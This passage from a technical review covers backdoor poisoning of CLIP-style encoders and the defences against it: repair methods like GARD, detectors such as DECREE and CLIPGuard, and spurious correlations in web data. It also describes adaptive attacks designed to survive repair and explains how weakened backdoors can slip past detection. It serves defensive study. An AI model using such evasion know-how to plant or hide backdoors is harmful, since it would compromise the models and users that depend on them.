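The paper also takes the best value over object categories. An image of a dog with a banana caption matches few of the banana concepts, so the pair gets less weight.

The researchers poisoned 0.01% of the training data and measured how often the top caption for a triggered image named the target. On COCO with a patch trigger, this happened in 90.66% of cases without a defence and 5.35% with CleanCLIP. Matching regions with concepts alone reduced the rate to 9.0%, constraining attention reduced it to 4.20%, and adding the weights reduced it to 0.9%. The attention constraint made the largest difference for a warping trigger, where a target caption appeared among the top ten in 88.38% of cases with matching alone, 7.20% with constrained attention and 0% with the full method.

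These results are encouraging, but the tests were small. With 100 test images, a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. For Flickr30k, the other dataset, 0.01% would be only about three images, far fewer than other researchers have needed to plant a backdoor. The researchers expect the method to do less well on charts or abstract text, where it is hard to list visual concepts, and they note that an attacker could use the caption to mislead the language model. Someone who has only a finished model would have to train it further with the method's extra losses, and the experiments don't cover repairing an existing backdoor.

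### GARD step by step

GARD avoids guessing the target, and it searches with both a whole-image perturbation and a patch. Wang and colleagues start from a backdoored model and 20,000 clean ImageNet images, 20 per class. Each has a simple caption such as "a photo of a dog". For every batch, GARD does the following:

1. It computes the embedding f(x) of each clean image, scaled to length 1, and treats it as a fixed anchor.
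2. It searches for a global perturbation δ that turns the embedding as far as possible:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[1-\cos(f(x+\delta),f(x))\big]$$

The condition on δ means that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than ε, which is 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

3. It searches separately for a local patch p. With P(x, p) as the image after GARD has pasted the patch into its centre, the search is

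$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\big[1-\cos(f(P(x,p)),f(x))\big]$$

The patch can take any colours, but it measures only 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the image.

4. It trains the encoder to move both altered images back to the anchor. For each type of alteration q, either global (g) or local (p), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_q=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[1-\cos(f(x_i^{q}),\mathrm{sg}[f(x_i)])\big]$$

where B is the batch size and sg stands for "stop gradient", which means that training can't move the anchor to meet the altered image.

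5. It adds CLIP's ordinary loss on the clean pairs, so that images stay aligned with their captions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GARD}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+0.8\,\mathcal{L}_g+0.8\,\mathcal{L}_p$$

Each search takes six small steps in the direction that most increases the movement. GARD then updates the encoder and searches again in the next batch, so each search targets the weaknesses that remain. With batches of 64 and ten passes over the data, GARD makes about 3,100 updates.

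Before building the full method, Wang and colleagues tested whether such searches find backdoors. They used 256 images and two ViT-B/32 models, both with the target "mushroom". On BadVision, the global search raised the average probability of "mushroom" by 30.61 percentage points and the local search by 0.03. On BadCLIP, whose trigger is a patch, the global search raised it by 0.11 points and the local search by 3.43. In both models, the search that suited the trigger raised "mushroom" more than any of the other 999 classes, while under the other search "mushroom" ranked below 140th.

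The 3.43 points for BadCLIP are modest, so the patch usually didn't reproduce the attack. The search patch was also in the centre and had four times the area of the real trigger, which was in a corner. A partial resemblance was enough to point towards the target, which is all that the toy encoder requires. Size mattered somewhat. The ASR after the full repair was 6.64% when the search patch was the same size as the trigger, but below 1% for every larger patch tested.

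### The comparison on six attacks

Wang and colleagues tested GARD against a plain patch, a blended pattern, the periodic pattern SIG, a larger white patch (BadEncoder), BadCLIP and BadVision. These are the ASRs on ImageNet:

| Encoder and attack | No defence | Pair loss only | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, plain patch | 99.92% | 44.09% | 31.46% | 41.16% | 6.10% | 0.10% |
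| ViT-B/32, blended | 99.86% | 75.71% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| ViT-B/32, SIG | 99.55% | 22.81% | 7.96% | 43.16% | 9.91% | 0.88% |
| ViT-B/32, BadEncoder | 99.38% | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.49% | 0.05% |
| ViT-B/32, BadCLIP | 99.94% | 89.61% | 77.48% | 19.59% | 4.70% | 0.82% |
| ViT-B/32, BadVision | 99.56% | 38.14% | 18.35% | 11.81% | 55.70% | 0.63% |
| ResNet-50, plain patch | 99.47% | 35.55% | 21.95% | 0.97% | 5.61% | 0.11% |
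| ResNet-50, blended | 99.20% | 0.19% | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| ResNet-50, SIG | 98.22% | 5.67% | 1.18% | 0.17% | 4.86% | 0.45% |
| ResNet-50, BadEncoder | 98.01% | 0.13% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 1.04% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-50, BadCLIP | 99.38% | 89.68% | 19.97% | 2.50% | 6.06% | 0.03% |
| ResNet-50, BadVision | 84.71% | 11.49% | 28.74% | 2.10% | 33.45% | 0.05% |

GARD is the only method below 1% in every row. Its advantage over PAR is much larger on ViT-B/32 than on ResNet-50, where PAR never left more than 2.5%. BadEncoder is a poor test for comparing the methods, because fine-tuning on clean pairs alone nearly eliminated it.

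After GARD, BadVision's attack success rate (ASR) was low, but its trigger still moved the average embedding by more than half the original distance. In retrieval, where GARD used 20,000 captioned web images, the ASR was 1.88% for BadCLIP and 2.56% for SIG, slightly higher than in classification.

GARD lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points on ViT-B/32 and 6.2 points on ResNet-50. These losses are smaller than they would otherwise be, because GARD trains on labelled ImageNet images and the test is ImageNet classification. Training on the same data with the pair loss alone raised the BadCLIP model's accuracy from 60.58% to 62.66%. In retrieval, where GARD didn't have this advantage, accuracy fell from 81.12% to 73.45% for SIG and from 81.20% to 76.42% for BadVision.

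Removing parts of the loss shows what each one does on ViT-B/32:

| Loss | ASR, BadCLIP | ASR, BadVision |
|---|---|---|
| Pair loss only | 99.90% | 73.87% |
| Pair loss and local term | 0.31% | 36.63% |
| Pair loss and global term | 99.84% | 0.97% |
| All three | 0.82% | 0.63% |

The global term does nothing against BadCLIP's patch, and the local term only halves BadVision's ASR. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the searches cause the repair. Ordinary adversarial training also searches for harmful whole-image perturbations, and it is similarly weak against patches. On ResNet-50, it left an ASR of 0.01% for the blended pattern, but 54.03% for the plain patch and 76.58% for BadCLIP.

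Sun and colleagues concluded that rebuilding the trigger is indispensable, which seems to contradict GARD's success. When they skipped the reconstruction and tuned the model on their universal perturbation, the ASR still averaged 53%. But they used one fixed pattern, 200 steps and a small group of neurons, while GARD repeats its search for every batch and can change the whole encoder. A network can easily learn to ignore one pattern and still respond to a similar one. No experiment has shown which of these differences matters.

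### How far the comparison can be trusted

The GARD paper is a recent preprint, and its developers ran all of the tests. That matters because results for the same defence vary a great deal between teams. These are three teams' ASRs for BadCLIP on ViT-B/32:

| Tested in | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Perturb and Recover* | 19.6% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Sun and colleagues | 79.36% | 76.37% | 0.17% | not tested |
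| Wang and colleagues | 77.48% | 19.59% | 4.70% | 0.82% |

Each team's own method performs best in its row. The teams used different backdoored models, which may explain much of the variation. Wang and colleagues followed Sun and colleagues in running PAR at a peak learning rate of 0.000005, a sixth of the rate in the original PAR paper. PAR has to change the model substantially, so the lower rate may have put it at a disadvantage.

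The methods in the main table also used different clean data. CleanCLIP, PAR and the pair loss alone used 500,000 web pairs, InverTune used 50,000 ImageNet images and GARD used 20,000. Wang and colleagues therefore reran every defence on GARD's 20,000 images. CleanCLIP's ASR rose to 99.92% for BadCLIP and 80.79% for BadVision, and PAR's rose to 99.86% and 77.71%. InverTune's stayed near 4% and 52%. This rules out the possibility that GARD did best only because ImageNet images are better for repair.

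The comparison is still unequal. If the number of passes stayed at ten, CleanCLIP and PAR trained for only a twenty-fifth as many steps on the smaller dataset as before. CleanCLIP took 215 minutes on 500,000 pairs, so it would need about 9 minutes on 20,000, compared with 42.5 for GARD. A fairer test would give each method the same data and computing time.

Both the rerun and the analysis of GARD's parts tested fine-tuning with the pair loss alone on the 20,000 images. BadVision's ASR was 82.89% in one and 73.87% in the other, although the described settings are the same, so such figures may vary by about nine points by chance. That variation wouldn't erase GARD's lead, but it makes small differences between the other methods hard to interpret.

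GARD also needs more clean data than its speed might suggest:

| Clean images | ASR, BadCLIP | ASR, BadVision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.62% | 87.59% |
| 5,000 | 3.75% | 61.10% |
| 10,000 | 2.10% | 15.91% |
| 20,000 | 0.82% | 0.63% |

With 1,000 images, GARD hardly affected BadVision. A smaller set again means fewer updates, so more passes over it might help. The images don't need to include the attacker's target. When Wang and colleagues removed all 20 images of the target, mushroom, BadCLIP's ASR was 0.03%.

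The repair data must be clean. Adding one triggered image with the target's label to the 20,000 raised BadCLIP's ASR after repair from 0.82% to 19.03%. Two such images raised it to 68.68% and twenty to 98.80%, while clean accuracy stayed near 60%. GARD's anchors may make the problem worse, because the model already places a triggered image near the target and GARD trains the encoder to keep it there.

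Wang and colleagues also tested GARD against attackers who know how it works. One version of the attack prepared the backdoor to survive a short simulated repair, and another trained the model to move less under GARD's own searches. GARD reduced the ASR below 1% in all four tests. In three of them, the ASR ended up lower than for the ordinary version of the same attack, so these adaptations may not have made the backdoor much harder to remove. Sun and colleagues got similarly good results for InverTune against adaptive attacks they designed, but Wang and colleagues later showed that a whole-image trigger could mislead it.

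GARD searches for faint whole-image changes and small patches, and the six attacks it was tested against are of the same two kinds. The tests leave out image warping, colour effects and the structured triggers from *Perturb and Recover*, such as overlaid text. GARD might remove these too, since its searches don't have to match a trigger closely. But without its local term, it failed against BadCLIP as completely as the pair loss did, which shows that a search gives little protection against a trigger outside its range.

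## Detecting a shortcut when the trigger is unknown

Repairing an encoder takes time and usually reduces its accuracy, so a user who downloads one would like to know beforehand whether it has a backdoor. A user who can't retrain the model might still want to recognise triggered images as they come in. Researchers have methods for both tasks that don't require knowledge of the trigger. Each method relies on an assumption about how a trigger affects the embeddings, and a model that nobody attacked can also fit that assumption.

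### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to a pattern that could activate its backdoor. For each class in a classifier, Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign every image to that class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor, since a clean model usually needs a large one. InverTune uses a similar search as one stage of its repair.

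An encoder on its own has no classes to go through. One could train a classifier on top of it and scan that, but Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, showed why this is unreliable. They took a backdoored encoder whose target was a picture of the digit one from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They trained classifiers for three tasks on this encoder and ran two scanners on each, Neural Cleanse and a method called ABS:

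| Task of the classifier | Includes the target? | Neural Cleanse (alarm above 2) | ABS (alarm above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Objects (STL-10) | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

The encoder was the same in all three rows, but the scanners raised an alarm only when the task included the attacker's target. For zero-shot classification, a list of captions can stand in for the classes, as it does in InverTune, so Feng and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say there is no classifier to scan. But such a scan covers only the captions on the list, and the attacker may have chosen another.

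Another approach is to train a detector on many clean and backdoored models. Feng and colleagues calculate that one such method would need 2,048 encoders of each kind. They say creating a backdoored encoder takes 48 hours. At that rate, training all 4,096 one after another would take more than 22 years.

### DECREE

Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, does not need a target. It relies on the fact that a backdoored encoder maps all triggered images to roughly the same place, wherever that is. On 1,024 images from CIFAR-10, adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between the images from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

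Like InverTune, DECREE learns a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel. With x̃ as the altered image and f as the encoder, it solves

$$\min_{m,p}\|m\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos\big(f(\tilde x_i),f(\tilde x_j)\big)>\beta$$

The quantity to minimise is the sum of the mask's values, in effect the area of the trigger. The condition requires the N altered images to have nearly the same embedding, with β as the minimum average similarity. (In the paper, m is the share of the original pixel that remains, which would make the formula favour the largest trigger. That is presumably a slip.)

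DECREE then compares the size of the pattern, as a share of the image, with a fixed threshold. For example, a 224 × 224 image has about 50,000 pixels. If a pattern of 500 pixels (1%) makes the encoder give all images similar representations, the encoder is suspect. If the search finds no such pattern smaller than 15,000 pixels (30%), the encoder is probably clean.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, and its accuracy was above 95% in most cases. Some of the encoders were trained on images alone, and others were CLIP-style encoders with either an image or a caption as the attack target. To run DECREE, the user needs the encoder's weights, because the search follows gradients through the network. The user also needs a set of clean images, but these don't have to come from the pretraining data.

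CLIP-style encoders with a caption as the target required a higher threshold. This case is the most relevant because poisoned image-caption pairs link a trigger to a caption. A user who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect can't tell which threshold to apply, and the higher one makes a false alarm on a clean encoder more likely.

### Why the search can miss a backdoor

Feng and colleagues limit their claims to fixed triggers, such as a patch, that work on images of every class except the target. A faint pattern over the whole image counts as large by the measure DECREE minimises, so an encoder with such a trigger could pass the test. InverTune's search picked the wrong target for some whole-image triggers for a related reason.

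Partial repair can also hide a backdoor from DECREE. Suppose the embedding of triggered image i mixes its ordinary content c_i with a direction b that all triggered images share:

$$z_i=\sqrt{1-a^2}\,c_i+a\,b$$

Here c_i and b have length 1 and are at right angles, and a is the strength of the backdoor. The similarity between two triggered images is then

$$\cos(z_i,z_j)=(1-a^2)\cos(c_i,c_j)+a^2$$

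If unrelated content has a similarity of 0.22, as in the clean encoder above, the strength a must be about 0.99 for triggered images to have a similarity of 0.99 to each other. At a strength of 0.7, their similarity is only 0.60. But if b points at the banana caption, each image still has a similarity of 0.7 to that caption, which would be more than enough to change the label. A weakened backdoor could therefore keep a high ASR without producing the tight cluster that DECREE looks for. This is a geometric argument and not a measured result, but it is a reason not to use DECREE alone to certify a repair.

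BadCLIP may avoid the cluster as well, because it places triggered images among the target's genuine ones.

### Checking an image against other wordings

A user who can't tell whether the encoder is clean can still examine each incoming image. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2025) introduced BDetCLIP, which uses a language model to write suitable and unsuitable descriptions of each class. A clean picture of a banana is much more similar to a suitable description of bananas than to an unsuitable one, while the similarity of a triggered picture hardly depends on the description.

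In *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a real picture of a banana lies close to both the caption "a photo of a banana" and its paraphrases, which they call deep matching. A triggered picture lies close to the target caption but not to its paraphrases, which they call shallow matching. The trigger seems to be linked more to a particular point in the representation space than to the caption's meaning.

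One finding is that triggered images are insensitive to the text, and the other is that they are very sensitive to its wording. Both can be true if the match depends on the exact caption. A good description of bananas and an unsuitable one both differ from that caption, so neither matches the triggered image closely.

Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, gives the following account of the method, called Subspace Detection, and of its results. For each image, it takes these steps:

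1. It lets the model choose a caption in the ordinary way.
2. It produces variants of the caption by paraphrasing, translation and changes of font, and computes their embeddings.
3. It fits a flat, low-dimensional surface to these embeddings. This approximates the region of the space that belongs to the concept.
4. It samples points on the surface that lie beyond the variants, in the direction away from the original caption. It drops those that no longer resemble the caption about as much as the variants do.
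5. It computes the average distance from the image's embedding to the sampled points and flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold.

With z_v as the image's embedding and z_1 to z_n as the sampled points, the score is

$$D(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|z_v-z_i\|$$

Suppose a real banana has a similarity of 0.30 to the caption and 0.28 to the sampled points, which gives distances of 1.18 and 1.20. A dog with the trigger might have similarities of 0.40 and 0.15, which gives distances of 1.10 and 1.30. The dog matches the caption better than the banana does, so caption similarity alone wouldn't reveal the trigger, but the dog is clearly further from the sampled points.

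The researchers tested the method on a ResNet-50 CLIP model with seven attacks. These are the average AUCs, where 50% is guessing:

| Test images | STRIP | SCALE-UP | Paraphrases only | Subspace Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 45.6% | 57.7% | 68.6% | 92.2% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 48.0% | 54.3% | 65.1% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.6% | 42.7% | 64.9% | 87.3% |

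SCALE-UP, like STRIP, is an older method for ordinary classifiers that alters the image and checks whether the prediction changes.

Sampling points in the opposite direction in step 4 lowered the AUC from 96.2% to 52.5% for a patch and from 93.1% to 24.6% for image warping. An AUC of 24.6% means the score mostly ranked clean images as more suspicious than triggered ones. The method was weaker against SIG, the periodic pattern, than against most other attacks.

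A user can't estimate the number of false alarms from an AUC alone. The summary also gives an F1 score of 0.913 on ImageNet, which combines the share of triggered images the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If those two shares were equal and half the test images had the trigger, the detector flagged about 9% of clean images. At that rate, a service where one image in 1,000 has a trigger would get about 95 false alarms for every triggered image it caught. This makes the method more useful for sending images to a second check than for rejecting them outright.

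Subspace Detection requires embeddings of images and texts, a small set of clean images to set the threshold, and a tool to write the variants, but no access to weights or gradients. Because it starts from the predicted caption, it doesn't apply directly to an image encoder used alone with a linear probe. Its signal would also weaken if an attack produced a match that held across paraphrases.

### Checking an image region by region

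Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, use the image side instead. If a small patch determines the embedding, covering the patch should move the embedding a long way. Their method, CLIPGuard, divides the image into a grid, masks one cell at a time and records how far the embedding moves. In the cells that matter most, a segmentation model outlines the separate objects and shapes. CLIPGuard then removes each of these segments, fills the gap with plausible background and computes a score:

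$$\text{Score}(s)=\alpha\,\|f(\hat x_s)-f(x)\|+\beta\,\Delta\mathrm{Sim}_s$$

Here x̂_s is the image without segment s, and ΔSim_s is the average drop in similarity to the captions that the model had ranked highest. α and β weight the two parts of the score. If the score exceeds a threshold, CLIPGuard removes the segment and passes on the rest of the image. It also stores the embeddings of removed segments so it can recognise a recurring trigger faster.

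Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested it on a ViT-B/16 with two datasets of ten classes each. Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet, although the paper's tables call it "ImageNet". The older attacks include patches and blended patterns, and the newer ones include BadCLIP:

| Dataset and attacks | ASR, no defence | ASR, CLIPGuard | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, CLIPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
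| STL-10, four older attacks | 98.41% | 3.22% | 90.04% | 83.95% |
| STL-10, three newer attacks | 96.64% | 3.49% | 88.87% | 83.40% |
| Imagenette, four older attacks | 98.07% | 4.18% | 58.26% | 54.69% |
| Imagenette, three newer attacks | 97.42% | 3.15% | 58.06% | 55.01% |

The paper reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate, but the accuracy figures put a lower limit on the false alarms. The encoder doesn't change, so a clean image can lose its correct label only if CLIPGuard has altered it. On STL-10 with the older attacks, accuracy fell by 6.1 points, so CLIPGuard altered at least 6.1% of the clean images. The true share is probably higher, since many altered images would keep their label. False alarms are to be expected because removing the dog from a photograph of a dog also moves the embedding and lowers its similarity to the predicted caption, so the score can separate the dog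 from a trigger only by the size of the effect.

SCAM, one of the newer attacks, uses images containing misleading words, which CLIP tends to treat as labels. It involves no backdoor. CLIPGuard reduced SCAM's attack success rate on STL-10 from 95.34% to 4.98%. This is useful, but it means that CLIPGuard finds influential regions whether or not anyone planted a backdoor that uses them.

Several of the paper's figures call for caution, and an independent test would be especially useful. Accuracy on Imagenette was below 60%, which is strange because its ten classes are supposed to be easy and the best published CLIP reached 76.2% on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In the tests against BadCLIP, CleanerCLIP's ASR was 19.87% on both datasets and PAR's was 30.40% on both, which is unlikely for separate measurements. The ASR for the blended trigger was only about 6%, but it is unclear why removing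 a few segments should stop a pattern that covers the whole image.

CLIPGuard needs only embeddings and similarity scores, so it could work with a model behind an online service. With an 8 × 8 grid, it took 0.16 seconds per STL-10 image and 0.95 seconds per Imagenette image. The researchers say it needs no clean data, but one of its thresholds depends on the dataset, so a user would need some images to set it.

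Like contrastive prompting, Subspace Detection and CLIPGuard leave the backdoor in the encoder.

### The birthday cakes

Researchers can run the same searches on models that no one is known to have attacked. Huang and colleagues ran their outlier detector on the original Conceptual Captions, without adding any poison. Among the most isolated images, they found 798 nearly identical pictures of birthday cakes, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of a number icon". The cakes made up only about 0.03% of the data, but 798 is more than ten times the 75 pairs that were enough for Bansal and colleagues' patch.

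Huang and colleagues then recovered a trigger for this caption by optimisation. They did this for a model they had trained on the dataset and for a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, whose training data was CC12M. To test the trigger, they added the cake caption to the 1,000 ImageNet captions and put the pattern on the test images. The first model assigned 92.4% of the images to the cake caption and the second 98.9%. (The project's web page gives 98.8%.)

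This shows that both models have a pattern that makes them match almost any picture to one odd caption. If the cakes caused it, a model can pick up a backdoor from ordinary web data without an attacker. The detector had singled out the cakes before anyone searched for a pattern, which supports the idea that they were the cause.

The experiment doesn't establish the cause, though. An optimised pattern can push even a clean model towards a chosen answer, so a high ASR means little without a comparison. One control would be to run the same search, with the same limit on the pattern's size, for ordinary captions such as "a photo of a banana". If those patterns also redirected over 90% of images, the result for the cake caption wouldn't be unusual. Huang and colleagues report no such control on the project page. A second control would be to repeat the search on a model trained without the 798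 pairs. If it still found an equally small and effective pattern for the cake caption, those pairs couldn't be the cause.

The result for the OpenCLIP model is ambiguous for the same reason. It is a replication if CC12M contains many copies of the same cakes, but otherwise it suggests that one can find such a pattern whether or not the model has seen those cakes.

Pasting a real cake from the dataset onto other pictures would also help, because the recovered pattern may not resemble anything in the training images. A pattern that occurs only after optimisation is less dangerous in practice than a cake in the corner of a photograph. The model can choose the cake caption only if it is one of the candidates, which it wouldn't be in most applications, although the pattern might still cause other mistakes.

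The cake captions are clumsy but correct, so a filter that removes false captions would keep them all, just as it keeps clean-label poisoned examples.

### Backdoors and ordinary features

It is hard to say whether the cakes are a backdoor or just something the model learned too well. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this kind of question can't be answered from the data alone. They study classifiers trained with labels, where defences usually treat poisoned examples as outliers. Statistics has reliable methods for removing outliers, but their guarantees depend on knowing how the clean data are distributed, for example that they follow a bell curve, and nobody knows this for photographs.

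Khaddaj and colleagues support the argument with two examples. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. The model trained on this data was more likely to answer "cat" whenever they added a hat to another picture. The second example uses a model trained on unmodified ImageNet. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes this model more likely to answer "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows.

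Two identical datasets could contain cats wearing hats, in one case because an attacker added the hats and in the other because of how the photographers worked. A detector that uses only the data to decide whether there was an attack must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. Inspecting the trained model doesn't help, because the same data and training procedure produce the same kind of model.

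It follows that every detector needs an assumption about the clean data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four in existing defences and say when each one fails:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the representation space | The attacker designs the trigger to keep them together |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size | The trigger is something like a hat |
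| Poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data | The labels are correct |
| Enough clean examples contain each important feature | Many important features are rare |

The methods for CLIP make similar assumptions. Huang and colleagues' outlier detector depends on the first. DECREE depends on the first and second, and CLIPGuard also needs the trigger to cover a limited area. Subspace Detection assumes that the attacker's link is shallow. None of these assumptions is unreasonable, but a method that does well against known attacks may still fail against one that breaks its assumptions.

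### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. For them a feature φ is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a red square". They define g_φ(k) as the model's average output on unseen examples with the feature when the training set contains exactly k others with it. The output can be, for instance, the probability of the label in the data. The strength of the feature is how much one more example adds:

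$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

Suppose 100 training images with a red square raise the probability of the attacker's label from 2% to 97%. Each image adds 0.95 percentage points on average. If 1,000 more images with grass raise the probability of the correct label from 80% to 81%, each adds 0.001 points. To measure how a model's output changes with the number of training images that contain a real trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data.

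The assumption that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data is appealing because it is tied to the harm a trigger can do. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first. Their algorithm flags and removes the examples with the strongest feature. They prove that it works when the assumption holds, and report that a faster approximation is effective against a range of standard attacks on classifiers.

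They didn't test contrastive training, but the definition is easy to adapt by using the similarity between an image and its caption as the output. A patch paired with false captions would probably count as very strong. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, 75 poisoned pairs produced an attack success rate of 95.26%, or about 1.3 points per pair. Their clean-label attack used 1,500 pairs to reach 83.58%, or less than 0.06 points per pair. These averages are crude, because the effect isn't linear and fewer pairs might have worked as well. But they suggest that the assumption is safer for false captions than for correct ones.

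Web data also contain far more candidates for the strongest feature than CIFAR-10 does. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, whereas a caption can be any text, and any group of near-duplicate images that share a caption gives the encoder a feature that predicts the text almost perfectly. The 798 cakes are one such group. Useful features can be strong too. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where one more picture quickly improves the model's accuracy on that breed. An algorithm that repeatedly removed the strongest feature from a web dataset might delete the cakes, a placeholder image and a breed of dog before the attacker's patch.

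Compute is another obstacle. Each training run on Huang and colleagues' data takes about 100 GPU-hours, so 100,000 runs would take 10 million GPU-hours. An approximation that needed only 1,000 runs would still take 100,000 GPU-hours, for a dataset less than a hundredth the size of CLIP's. After the algorithm ranked the features, a person would still have to look at each one and decide whether the caption should depend on it.

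## Removing spurious correlations that nobody planted

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a concept that holds in the training data but not in general, such as the link between water and ducks. Encoders learn such links even from data that nobody has attacked, and the birthday cakes in Conceptual Captions are probably an example. Developers can often see and name the feature, which makes it much easier to target than an unknown trigger. But the feature is usually common and sometimes useful, so removing it can hurt the model's performance.

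### What encoders learn from ordinary data

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for encoders that are right for the wrong reasons. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around him. To find out why an encoder places two images close together, the researchers used BiLRP, which traces the similarity of the two embeddings back through the network to pairs of regions, one in each image.

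Their medical example uses PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model fine-tuned on radiology images and captions. They trained a classifier on top of it to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two sources: a large older collection without COVID cases and a smaller one with both positive and negative scans. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the smaller collection alone, where the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the negative scans. BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-positive scans to written annotations on both images.

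The 40% is only 10 of 25 scans. All the positive scans also came from the smaller collection, so the classifier could treat any sign of that collection as evidence of COVID. The errors therefore don't show how much the written text contributed.

A second experiment tests text more directly. The researchers trained linear classifiers on frozen encoders to distinguish eight kinds of truck from ImageNet. BiLRP had shown that CLIP matched garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the photograph, so they inserted a logo into every test image, which made it useless as a clue. In a similar test with 16 kinds of fish, they kept only the images that contained people and rebalanced the classes. These are the accuracies:

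| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy because of the logo. In the fish test, even the encoder trained with labels lost 2 points, so pictures with people are probably harder in general. SimCLR lost 1.6 points more than that encoder, and Barlow Twins, which like SimCLR learns from altered views of images, lost 5.5 points more.

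Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training methods. Text and faces help CLIP match an image to its caption, while a person in the centre of a picture stays visible after cropping and so helps the other two models match views of the same image. They conclude that the learning method matters more than the data. The table is consistent with this, but CLIP was also trained on different images, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

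Text in images also affects other models. *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced ImageNet-W, a version of the ImageNet test set with a watermark added to the images. The watermark lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the researchers report that it affects nearly every modern vision model.

Backgrounds are the other well-documented case. Waterbirds is a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs and correctly identified only about 42% of spiders on a beach, below the 50% expected from guessing.

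CLIP had a reputation for relying less on such cues than classifiers trained on ImageNet. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers had typically designed the tests around the ImageNet classifiers. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, compares animals in common backgrounds with the same animals in plausible but unusual ones. CLIP models with various encoders and training data all lost accuracy on the unusual backgrounds, which had little effect on ImageNet classifiers. Wang, Lin and colleagues also conclude from a theoretical analysis that CLIP's training loss provides no additional robustness.

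CounterAnimal may have the opposite bias, since it captures shortcuts that CLIP models learn. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but much worse with writing in images and with ambiguous words such as "crane". Its search found more than 220 failures of these and similar kinds. Which type of model relies more on shortcuts evidently depends on which shortcuts are tested. Both studies found that larger CLIP models are less affected.

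### Why cleaning the pairs does little

A photograph of a duck on a pond with the caption "a duck on a pond" is a good training pair, so filtering and re-matching have nothing to correct. The shortcut comes from how often ducks and water occur together.

A developer could change the proportions by deleting examples, but this can discard most of the data. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs of waterbirds, 9,500 of them on water, and 10,000 of landbirds, 9,500 of them on land. To make the background uninformative, the developer must cut the two larger groups to 500 photographs each, which leaves 2,000 of the original 20,000. Before deleting anything, someone must label the background of all 20,000. A second shortcut would require another round of cuts.

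Filtering by isolation could even strengthen the spurious correlation. Waterbirds on land are rare, so a detector that removes unusual images might delete the examples that contradict the shortcut. This follows from how such detectors work, but nobody seems to have measured it.

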